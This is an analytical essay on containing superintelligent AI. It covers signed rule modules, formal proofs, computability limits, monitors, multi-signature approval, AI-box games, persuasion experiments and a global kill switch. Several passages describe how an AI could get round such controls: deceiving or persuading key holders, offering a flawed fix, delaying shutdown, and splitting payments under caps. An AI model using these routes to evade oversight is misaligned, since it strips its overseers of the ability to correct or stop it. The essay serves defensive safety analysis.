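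The officials write the rules in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter inside the module translates them into formal ones. A valid signature doesn't show that the translation is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language. The interpreter needn't be a language model, and a restricted vocabulary with one fixed translation for each phrase would be much safer. The officials could also test the formal version on examples and sign that version instead.

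### An adversary that knows everything

Wang and colleagues make their adversary as bad as they can. It wants a catastrophe, has the complete design and source code, knows every vulnerability and can work out the best possible attack. They then make three assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls are on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks. It doesn't, for example, use a robot to solder its own wire to the brakes.
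- People can write rules that keep the system safe if the module enforces them fully.

The first two assumptions put the AI at degree 1 with respect to the controller, however much it controls elsewhere. The third is much harder to meet. Wang and colleagues relax it by requiring the rules to cover only current and near-future risks, since people can update them later. That is sensible for a technology that changes slowly, but a superintelligence might discover a risk before people do, and they would then update the rules only after it had used the discovery.

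### What the prototype did

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, planned routes across square maps on which only some squares were road. Wang and colleagues generated ten random maps of each size and tested each ten times. The model alone succeeded in 90% of the tests on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 and 10% on 7 × 7, but with the module it succeeded in every test.

But besides blocking illegal moves, the module told the model what was wrong and let it try again until the move was legal. With enough attempts, a program that picked its moves at random would also reach the destination on any map that had a route. The perfect score therefore shows that the module enforced the map's rules and that feedback helps a weak planner. It isn't evidence of how the module would handle an adversary, because GPT-4o-mini wasn't trying to get around the module.

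Three further tests covered tampering. Linux blocked an altered copy of the module from running, an altered rule file from opening, and another program from opening the port to the steering. These standard Linux protections worked as intended, but they were not attacked by anyone with the knowledge that Wang and colleagues assume their adversary has.

### What the formal proof establishes

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that the AI can't break the mechanism. Let c be the AI's command, s the state of the car and q the approved rules. The proof has four main steps:

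1. There are rules q for which the corrected command, rectify(c, q, s), is acceptable in state s, whatever c is.
2. The controller loads only a module with a valid signature, so the loaded module is the approved one.
3. The module loads only rules with a valid signature, so the loaded rules are q.
4. Whatever the AI sends, the module's output is therefore acceptable.

The first step is the assumption about sufficient rules, written in symbols. Wang and colleagues don't derive it, and they put the completeness of the rules outside the scope of their paper. The assumption is easy to satisfy for some systems. If doing nothing is always acceptable, as it may be for the example server, the rule "refuse everything" satisfies it but makes the AI useless. That rule fails for a car, because doing nothing at 90 km/h before a bend is unsafe. Limiting each command is not enough either. A car that brakes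 at 6 m/s² needs about 52 metres to stop from that speed, so once it is 30 metres from a wall, there may be no acceptable command left. The rules have to keep the car out of such states in advance. Even if sufficient rules exist, the officials still have to find and sign them.

A smaller problem is the proof's claim that two different files never have the same hash. Such pairs must exist, but they are too hard to find. The claim could be corrected to reflect this, but the proof would then hold only against an adversary with limited computing power, however clever it is. Wang and colleagues already accept this limit in their key-search calculation, which assumes a finite number of processors.

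The proof also assumes that checking a signature means using the public key to turn it back into the signed value. RSA works roughly like this, but ECDSA and Ed25519, which Wang and colleagues also propose to use, don't. The standard's code for Ed25519, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, takes the public key, the message and the signature as inputs. Microchip's *Verifying an ECDSA Signature (Compliant with FIPS 186-2)* describes a service that takes a hash and a signature and returns a status. Neither recovers the message. To repair the proof, Wang and colleagues could define a check that returns yes or no, and assume that nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes the check for something the key's owner never signed. Cryptographers already use this definition, and Wang and colleagues cite it elsewhere in the paper.

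The third step seems to contain a mistake. The printed equation compares the hash of q with itself, leaving out the rules the module has loaded. Replacing q with the loaded rules on one side fixes this. The proof should also include the version number check from the prototype's design, because old rules still have a valid signature.

A more serious gap is that the proof covers only the module's output and doesn't establish that the steering receives no other commands. Wang and colleagues rely on Linux to block every other route to the steering, and on a TPM to confirm that nobody has altered Linux. Unaltered Linux can still have flaws, and they define the adversary as knowing all of them. They also suggest building the module on existing rule engines such as Drools, but Drools is a large Java program, which is hard to reconcile with a checker small enough to prove correct. Engineers could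 fix these problems by running a purpose-built module on a verified kernel such as seL4, though this would take a lot of work.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a better proof for PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out an AI agent's requests. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action, so the result doesn't depend on how clever or well-meaning the AI is. The proof tool Dafny confirmed that, for every sequence of actions, the framework reads files only inside one folder, uses only approved tools and stops at a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney state that the guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have goes through the framework.

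Their work also shows how a sound proof can fail to establish that a program is safe. They had AI models write the specifications from a template. When the template didn't fit the program and the models could read the program's code, the models left the problem field empty. The safety condition for that field was then true, just as "every file on this list is approved" is true of an empty list. The specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

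With these repairs, Wang and colleagues' design could support the strong claim that an AI that can only send commands cannot make the controller break its rules. But no repair to the proof can give us a reason to think the rules are sufficient.

### Rules that nobody can yet write

The fourth premise of the case for a trust layer was that nothing the specification permits does serious harm. This is realistic for steering, because the harm depends on a few quantities that the car can measure, and engineers understand how they are related.

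To check a drug design against a rule that the molecule must not injure patients, software would have to predict what it does in human bodies over many years. Companies still run clinical trials because they can't calculate this. Whether a program is harmless depends partly on who runs it and on what, since a tool that finds security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. The outcome of a business plan depends on how customers, competitors and governments react. Many desirable specifications need a model of the AI's surroundings, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has a good enough one for these three examples.

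People also know many things that they can't write down as rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but couldn't program the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Similarly, an experienced doctor or investor may recognise a bad proposal but be unable to write a test for it that a simple module could apply.

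*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete specification is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The rules for an AI that can only move a lift up and down needn't mention fraud, because it can't commit any. But an AI that writes documents can affect the world through anything its readers might do in response, so an omission in its rules matters much more.

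The operators could fall back on a cautious substitute, such as permitting only molecules that have already passed trials, but such a rule also refuses many harmless things. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that if programs can run indefinitely, any rulebook that never admits a bad program must also refuse some safe one, even when the safety requirement is as simple as "never perform this operation". He suggests that the gatekeeper instead use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Harmless programs that fall between the two can be left out without reducing safety. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones, which is more reassuring for ordinary software than for a superintelligence's.

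### Five hundred permitted payments

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the AI on the example server also pays suppliers, and the operators want to limit losses to $100,000 a day. They write a rule that caps each payment at $10,000. The AI then sends 500 payments of $9,900 in one day. The module allows every payment because each is below the cap, and the operators lose $4.95 million.

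In Wang and colleagues' design, the module's decision depends only on the current command, the rules and the current state, and its logic stores nothing between commands. It can't notice the pattern unless something else keeps count and reports the total as part of the state. The remedy is to keep a running total T and allow a payment v only if

T + v ≤ 100,000

and then add v to T. After ten payments of $9,900 the total is $99,000, and the module refuses the eleventh.

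*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a similar rule, which caps the daily total for each recipient. Under this rule alone, the AI could pay 50 recipients $99,000 each in one day. A cap on the overall daily total prevents this, but the AI can still send $99,000 just before midnight and another $99,000 just after. The module also needs a clock that the AI can't change. Ray also proves that a checker of this kind can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and the checker can recognise that step from its records. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

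When people can state a limit on a total, they can also prove that no series of permitted steps exceeds it. For the daily cap, the day's total T starts at zero and every allowed payment leaves it at or below $100,000, so it stays there after any number of payments. *Tether* (2026) applies this method to AI agents, using proofs that a language model wrote for the proof assistant Lean to show that seven safety conditions hold after every finite sequence of actions its policy allows.

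These proofs assume that the checker's records are complete. If the AI can also pay suppliers through a second bank missing from the records, T is wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studied recorded attacks on AI agents and found that the value of such rules depends as much on what the records contain as on what the rule language can express.

The method worked for payments because the operators knew which quantity to add up. If the AI instead advises a company for a year, each piece of advice may be reasonable while the advice as a whole makes the company dependent on the AI, or gradually makes its staff more willing to grant the AI more access. Nobody knows how to define a T for these effects.

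### The price of narrow outputs

When nobody can judge an AI's outputs, the safest approach is to allow fewer possible outputs. If a steering command has 1,024 possible values, engineers can test every one at every speed. A page of 3,000 letters and spaces has about 10⁴²⁹⁴ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones for anyone to examine in advance.

An AI that helps to find medicines could be limited to choosing one of 100 compounds that have already passed safety trials. The worst it could then do is waste time by choosing one that doesn't work. If it could propose any molecule, it might cure a disease, but it might also propose something with an effect that nobody thinks to test for. It would be more useful because its answers wouldn't be limited to a list that people have already checked. Narrow answers also add up, since 1,000 yes-or-no answers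 can carry as much information as a short message.

Moon and Varshney find the same trade-off in software. A short list of specific allowed actions gives a strong guarantee. If one of those actions is "run any command", the guarantee is weak, because that action includes nearly every other.

Some studies have measured how much useful work current systems lose to such checks, though with weak agents and imperfect checkers. Ray ran an agent through 949 tests containing hostile text meant to redirect it. A strict checker, itself based on a small language model, reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter checker blocked 12% of actions and barely affected the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which 94%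 of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They rate most of the main findings in this field, which rest on one or two studies each, as very uncertain.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which fixed checks before each action improved safety and increased the number of tasks completed. Without them, the agent sometimes broke a rule unnoticed, damaged the data it was working on, and then couldn't finish the task. A check does little to reduce an agent's usefulness when it blocks only things the task never required. Safety and usefulness conflict when the most valuable outputs are also the ones nobody knows how to check, and a superintelligence would presumably produce many of those.

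### Protecting one system at a time

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that protecting a particular machine doesn't require a definition of harm. Moon and Varshney use the comparison of a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set limit whatever caused the pressure to rise. A module between the AI and a reactor, power station or payment system could work the same way, even if the AI were unrestricted elsewhere. Wang and colleagues mostly have such critical systems in mind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for formal verification, which could keep an agent within approved systems and secure a large share of vulnerable components, though it would not remove every risk.

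This reply is convincing when there are few dangerous actions, sensors can measure what matters, and the machine has a safe state it can return to. A steering limit meets these conditions if the car can also brake and stop. A machine that makes DNA is harder to protect, because a list of known dangerous sequences doesn't include new ones.

A module also protects only the machine it is installed on, and only against the harm its rules describe. An AI that can't overheat the reactor can look for a factory without a module. A thousand cars that each obey their speed and steering limits can still block the roads to a hospital.

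## Whether computability theory rules containment out

The objections so far concern particular weaknesses, such as a flaw in a hypervisor or a rule that nobody can write down. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that containment is impossible in principle. A revised version with the same title appeared in a journal in 2021 and reached the public through announcements such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The mathematics is sound, but it proves much less than these titles imply.

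### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because one that hasn't stopped after a week might stop the day after.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were one, called halts(P, x), which always gives the right answer about program P running on input x. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

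1. It runs halts(P, P) to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if halts predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a property of behaviour, such as always giving an even number, and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

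Alfonseca and colleagues describe Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any such property of a program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem covers a program's behaviour and not its description, so anyone can check whether a program has at most 100 states. Comparing a file's hash with an allow-list also checks the description, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

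### A program that computes first and does harm afterwards

The argument against containment has four premises:

1. A superintelligence is a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world.
2. R can carry out any computation that any computer can, and D can contain any input for it.
3. R has at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
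4. To contain R, a control procedure must stop it if it would harm people and allow it to run otherwise.

The control procedure therefore needs a harm detector, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and is always right. To show that there can't be one, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs HarmHumans(). HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm detector could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

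For example, suppose T searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has yet proved it. To classify this short program correctly, the harm detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem rules out a procedure that classifies every program correctly, but a procedure can still classify many programs correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in their definition of the halting problem, and add that approximate methods can at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

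The journal version even introduces the theorem by supposing that people have already contained the AI perfectly and are testing it in confinement. The question is whether they could ever be certain that it is harmless enough to release. A negative answer would be a reason to keep the AI confined, but would not show whether it could get out.

### Particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the seL4 proof, because that proof is about one kernel.

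Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to argue that even tiny programs can be too hard to analyse. The puzzle is to find which Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with a given number of states. When they wrote, the record for five states was 4,098 symbols, after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved them all and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes settle every case of a limited size, but larger sizes soon become much harder. One six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

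Knowing which program will run is not enough to predict its behavior if its input can be anything. A Python interpreter is one particular program, but predicting what it will do with an arbitrary file is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do. CSER suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This would help with prediction, but it's difficult to reconcile with an AI whose job is to write and run software. CSER also concedes that programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

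Real computers have finite memory, so in principle their behaviour is decidable. An observer could run a machine with no outside input until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so this is useless as a general method. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems so that they always stop after a finite number of steps. That would remove one obstacle to analysing them, but a program that always stops can still do harm before it does.

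### Containing a program without predicting it

Premise 4 requires the control procedure to allow every harmless program, which is more than safety requires. A checker could analyze HaltHarm for a minute and refuse to run it if the analysis gave no answer. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the checker has refused a harmless program, but nobody gets hurt. Iyad Rahwan, who helped prove the theorem, says in the Max Planck Society's announcement that it makes the containment algorithm "unusable". But a time limit with refusal as the default prevents the checker from running forever, and the checker can then be designed to err only by refusing harmless programs. Proof-carrying code applies the same principle by refusing to run any program without a valid proof.

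A trust layer can also let HaltHarm start. Suppose the harmful operation on the example server is opening a network connection. The reference monitor lets the program search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture for as long as the operators like, and blocks the connection if the program ever requests it. Blocking it doesn't require predicting whether the program will make that request, so the program used in the impossibility proof is easy to contain.

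*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* makes a similar objection. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that the proof doesn't apply to safeguards in the environment, because it assumes that the protection is in the AI's own code and that people must predict the AI's behaviour. The proof does assume prediction, but it doesn't assume that the protection is in the AI's code. The control procedure of Alfonseca and colleagues is a separate program that examines the AI from outside, and it still fails. A safeguard in the environment therefore avoids the theorem only if it restricts what the AI can do instead of predicting what it will do.

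This depends on the monitor recognising the harmful operation. It can recognise a request for a network connection, but a persuasive answer that does harm is made up of ordinary sentences. Recognising such an answer is a serious problem for containment, but it isn't the halting problem, because the answer is finished text, with no program left to run.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility argument to AIs that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. But if the AI has no route to the network card, it can't create one by rewriting itself. The theorem also doesn't apply if the trust layer permits only a small, fixed set of modifications, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges.

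He also proves that any checker that approves a program based on its behaviour on finitely many inputs can be fooled. If the checker tests documents 1 to 1,000, a program can behave well on those and badly on all the others. This is a real limit of testing, but his definition covers only checkers that observe behaviour. A checker that reads the code can verify a proof about infinitely many inputs, such as the earlier proof that a program never reads outside its list, whatever the list's length.

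### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can do if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. The monitor observes only the current run and can't look ahead or find out what the program would have done in other circumstances.

One policy it can enforce is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read one:

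1. At the start, it allows every step.
2. When the program reads a file, the monitor allows this and records it.
3. From then on, it allows everything except sending. If the program tries to send a message, the monitor stops it first.

Although no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a message after reading a file, a monitor with one bit of memory can prevent a program from doing so.

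Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged by itself, every violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo a violation. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, which are policies that require that some specified bad thing never happens.

A ban on leaking secrets fails the first condition. Suppose two programs each read a confidential file that contains a single bit. One always answers "yes", while the other answers "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. When the bit is 1, both programs can take the same visible steps, but only the second leaks the secret. A monitor watching this run can't tell which program leaks, because that depends on what each would have answered if the bit had been 0.

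The operators can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading. The ban prevents this leak, but it also stops the program that always answers "yes". Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks all enforce something stricter than the absence of leaks. The example server is meant to read documents and answer questions about them, so the ban would block every answer.

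A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it can't prevent the bad event. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. It could enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Monitors that can also insert or replace actions, as the rule module in *Governable AI* does with steering commands, can enforce some further policies.

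The monitor must also be isolated from the program and receive every relevant step, much as Anderson required. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and the definition of "send" must include them all.

### Whether a right can spread

A monitor usually consults a table of rights, and on most computers programs can change that table. For example, the owner of a file can let someone else read it, and that person may be able to pass the right on. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether operators can tell in advance if a right could ever spread to someone who shouldn't have it.

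It is sometimes easy to prove that nobody can gain a particular right. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, gives an example in which Alice owns a file but nobody has the right to read any file. The only command that grants this right requires the person granting it to have it already, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone.

In general, however, no procedure can answer the question. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that the table can simulate a Turing machine. Each user stands for one cell of the machine's memory, and the rights that users hold stand for the symbols in those cells. The commands that change rights carry out the machine's steps, adding a user whenever the machine needs more memory. A certain right appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state, so predicting whether that right will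 appear would solve the halting problem.

Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and repaired them. They confirmed that the question is undecidable for several definitions of a leak. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* adds that this remains true of monotonic systems, where nobody can remove rights, users or files. But there are restricted systems for which a procedure exists:

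| System | Can a procedure always tell whether a right could spread? |
|---|---|
| Any system in the 1976 model | No |
| Nothing can be removed | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes |
| No command creates users or files | Yes, but the work may be impractical |
| A specific system published by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976 | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The last entry comes from O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Allowing only one change per command is too restrictive for most real systems. Even creating a file in Unix takes two changes, one to create the file and one to record its owner.

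Harrison and colleagues didn't think their result should discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases, as seL4's developers later did. The example server can be an even simpler case, because if the AI and its programs have no command that changes the table, their rights stay the same.

### The price of caution

Pérez-Acle's proof about rulebooks showed that a checker that never admits a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. If the checker always gives an answer, it must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would turn it into a perfect harm detector, which cannot exist. This holds even if nobody knows how to find the list.

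The refused programs may be ones that nobody needs. Harrison and colleagues give an encouraging example from the design of programming languages. A language's grammar is ambiguous if some text can be read in two ways, and no procedure can detect this for every grammar. Designers use a conservative test, called LR(k), which accepts only unambiguous grammars. It also rejects some unambiguous ones, but most programming languages pass it.

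A programmer can also often rewrite a program that the checker refused. If the Goldbach search doesn't need the network, the programmer can remove the code that opens a connection, and the checker can then approve the program without having to settle any question about prime numbers. An AI that writes code for a conservative checker could learn to write programs that are easy to approve.

Gumbau Mezquita is less optimistic. He accepts that restrictions can contain an AI, but argues that each one makes the AI less useful. A monitor with a simple rule language prevents the AI from making decisions that the language can't express. If every action needs a proof, the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated for the checker. If the system must stop for a new check after each modification, it is unavailable during the check. None of the theorems shows how large these losses will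 be, because that depends on the work the operators want done.

Blocking all use of the network card loses almost no useful work, since analysing documents doesn't require a connection. More is lost when the checker refuses every program by the AI that it can't clear in time. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the AI submits 1,000 programs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker clears 600 harmless ones within its time limit. It refuses the other 400, of which 390 are harmless. The operators can't tell which 10 refusals were justified without studying the programs further. Some of the 390 may be the most useful work the AI did that day, so the operators will be tempted to make exceptions.

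## The people who operate the trust layer

If a cautious checker refuses a program that somebody needs, a person has to decide whether to make an exception. The last premise of the case for a trust layer was that the AI doesn't trick, persuade, bribe or threaten the people who build and run it. On the example server, the AI could try this on people in several jobs:

| Job | What the AI gains by deceiving the person who does it |
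|---|---|
| Signing the allow-list | Permission to run a program with a flaw it can use |
| Approving updates to the trust layer | A change to the checker itself |
| Reading alarms | More time after a real warning |
| Repairing machines | A new cable, or a part with altered firmware |
| Switching the AI off | A delay, perhaps a long one |

These people could help the AI escape without meaning to. Suppose the AI reports a real flaw in the hypervisor and supplies a fix that closes it but opens a subtler one. If the staff refuse the fix, they leave a known flaw open. They could write their own fix from the AI's report, but this takes longer, and they would be under pressure to hurry.

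If nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false, the staff will probably make it less sensitive after a few months. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it raises 100 alarms a day and one alarm a year is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than eight hours a day, and only one check in 36,500 would find anything.

### Approval by several key holders

To avoid relying on one person, the operators can give keys to N people and have the trust layer accept a change only if at least M of them sign it. If three of five keys are required, an attacker who steals or buys two can't approve anything, and the operators can lose two without locking themselves out. A simple program can count the valid signatures.

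The protection depends on the holders making separate mistakes. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one of them to sign a bad update. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that at least three sign is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose all five holders receive the same message, such as a false report of an attack in progress, and it has a 5% chance of convincing everyone. If it doesn't, the AI has a 5.3% chance of persuading each holder independently. Each holder still has about a 10% chance of being persuaded, but the chance of the AI getting three signatures rises to about 5.1%, nearly six times as high. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the AI's chance of success to 1 in 100,000 if it had to persuade each holder independently, but would leave it at about 5% with the shared message.

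Adding key holders therefore helps much less than making them independent. Five engineers who read the same dashboard and trust the same colleague provide little more protection than one. The operators could choose holders from different organisations and have each of them rebuild the update from source, check its hash on a computer the AI has never had access to, and write down a decision before talking to the others. The separate computer matters because a holder using a screen the AI controls might read about one update while signing another.

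Switching the AI off needs a different rule. If stopping it also takes three of five holders, the AI can keep running by persuading three of them to wait. It's safer to let any one holder stop the AI and to require several to restart it, much as Guillotine's administrators have to vote only to loosen its restrictions. But if each of five holders stops the AI by mistake once a year, the service goes down five times a year.

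### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky used a role-play to try to show that a person guarding an AI might let it out. One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and then, in July 2002, against David McFadzean. Both released him, even though he had promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they didn't. He later wrote that he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

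The rules of the AI box game forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper must also release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a release by trickery doesn't count. The game therefore doesn't test the danger that matters most for a key holder, which is that they might sign a harmful update believing it is a repair.

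In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, Tuxedage, describes winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, then changing Yudkowsky's rules because they seemed inadequate.

These games are weak evidence. There have been few of them, the players volunteered, and surprising wins are more likely to be written up than losses. Yudkowsky's rules also keep the conversations secret unless both players agree to publish them, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeeper. The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape, which may have made them more willing to give in. On the other hand, the AI player was only human and usually had just a few hours. The games show that some people who expected to refuse can be talked into agreeing, but not how often this would happen to a trained key holder.

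*The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence that can converse with someone should do at least as well as the human players. The slides therefore treat the choice of who may read which outputs as part of containment. They describe publishing an output as much riskier than showing it to developers, and an output as safer if the AI produced it for a known purpose other than persuasion. The strictest policy they mention allows only a few multiple-choice questions.

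### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

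The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, apart from the random members of the public, who competed for £10 bonuses. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions compared with the control group:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
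| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

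The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

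The operators can have the trust layer limit each message to 50 words and delay it by 90 seconds, even though it can't judge whether a message is manipulative. On this evidence, doing so would bring the models in the study down to the level of a very good human persuader. Much fraud would still be possible, since human con artists succeed too, and a superintelligence might have better methods than piling up facts.

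The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded within months. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a second donation, about four and a half months after the first. A waiting period before important changes might therefore help, if the holders have to sign again at the end and the AI can't contact them in the meantime. Without a waiting period, the fading doesn't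 matter much, because a signature takes effect immediately.

Breaking a security procedure is very different from giving away a few pence or changing one's mind about a policy. A key holder knows that the AI may be hostile, can ask colleagues for advice and could lose a job over a mistake. These differences probably make persuasion harder, but the experiments didn't test them. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The AI can also try many times and needs only M successes.

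### A kill switch on every device

A trust layer around one server does nothing about an AI that has already left it or that somebody built without one. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, who proposed the watchdogs, therefore want a switch in every computing device that can remove a superintelligence from all of them. According to *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, it would work as follows:

1. People decide to use the switch and send a signal by radio or over the internet. A device also acts on its own if a regular "All-OK" signal stops arriving.
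2. The device enters a safe mode that locks out the AI and its programs, while its owner notices no difference.
3. The device erases the AI's code and data, or keeps running as a trap for surviving copies.
4. People retrofit or destroy the devices that have no switch.

The AI could keep a backup in an officially controlled "shelter", which is meant to give it less reason to resist. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also hope the threat of the switch would deter an AI from attacking.

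The All-OK signal addresses the risk that the AI kills or disables everyone who has the authority to act. But it also lets anyone who can interrupt the signal set off the switch. The designers could have devices wait a week before reacting to an interruption, but that would also give the AI a week to act before the devices respond.

In *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, Donald Hobson, a mathematics graduate, criticised a companion paper on the switch. His first objection is that people would learn of the AI too late, because it would act openly only once discovery no longer posed much of a threat to it. *Principles* partly concedes this, since it says that reliable detection on unprepared devices is most likely impossible.

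Hobson next considers those unprepared devices. A disconnected hard drive can't erase itself when a signal goes out, because erasing takes power. He imagines a solar-powered sheep counter still running in a field after the farmer who built it has died, with nobody aware that it exists. Information can also survive on paper, and he suggests that the key ideas for building a similar AI might fit on a postcard.

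The sheep counter is less worrying than it sounds, because it couldn't run anything like a current frontier model, which needs powerful accelerators and a lot of memory. It could store a page of code, but someone would need a large computer to turn that code into a superintelligence. The number of ordinary devices is a bigger problem. If the switch worked on 99.99% of 20 billion devices, it would miss two million, and some of these might be servers.

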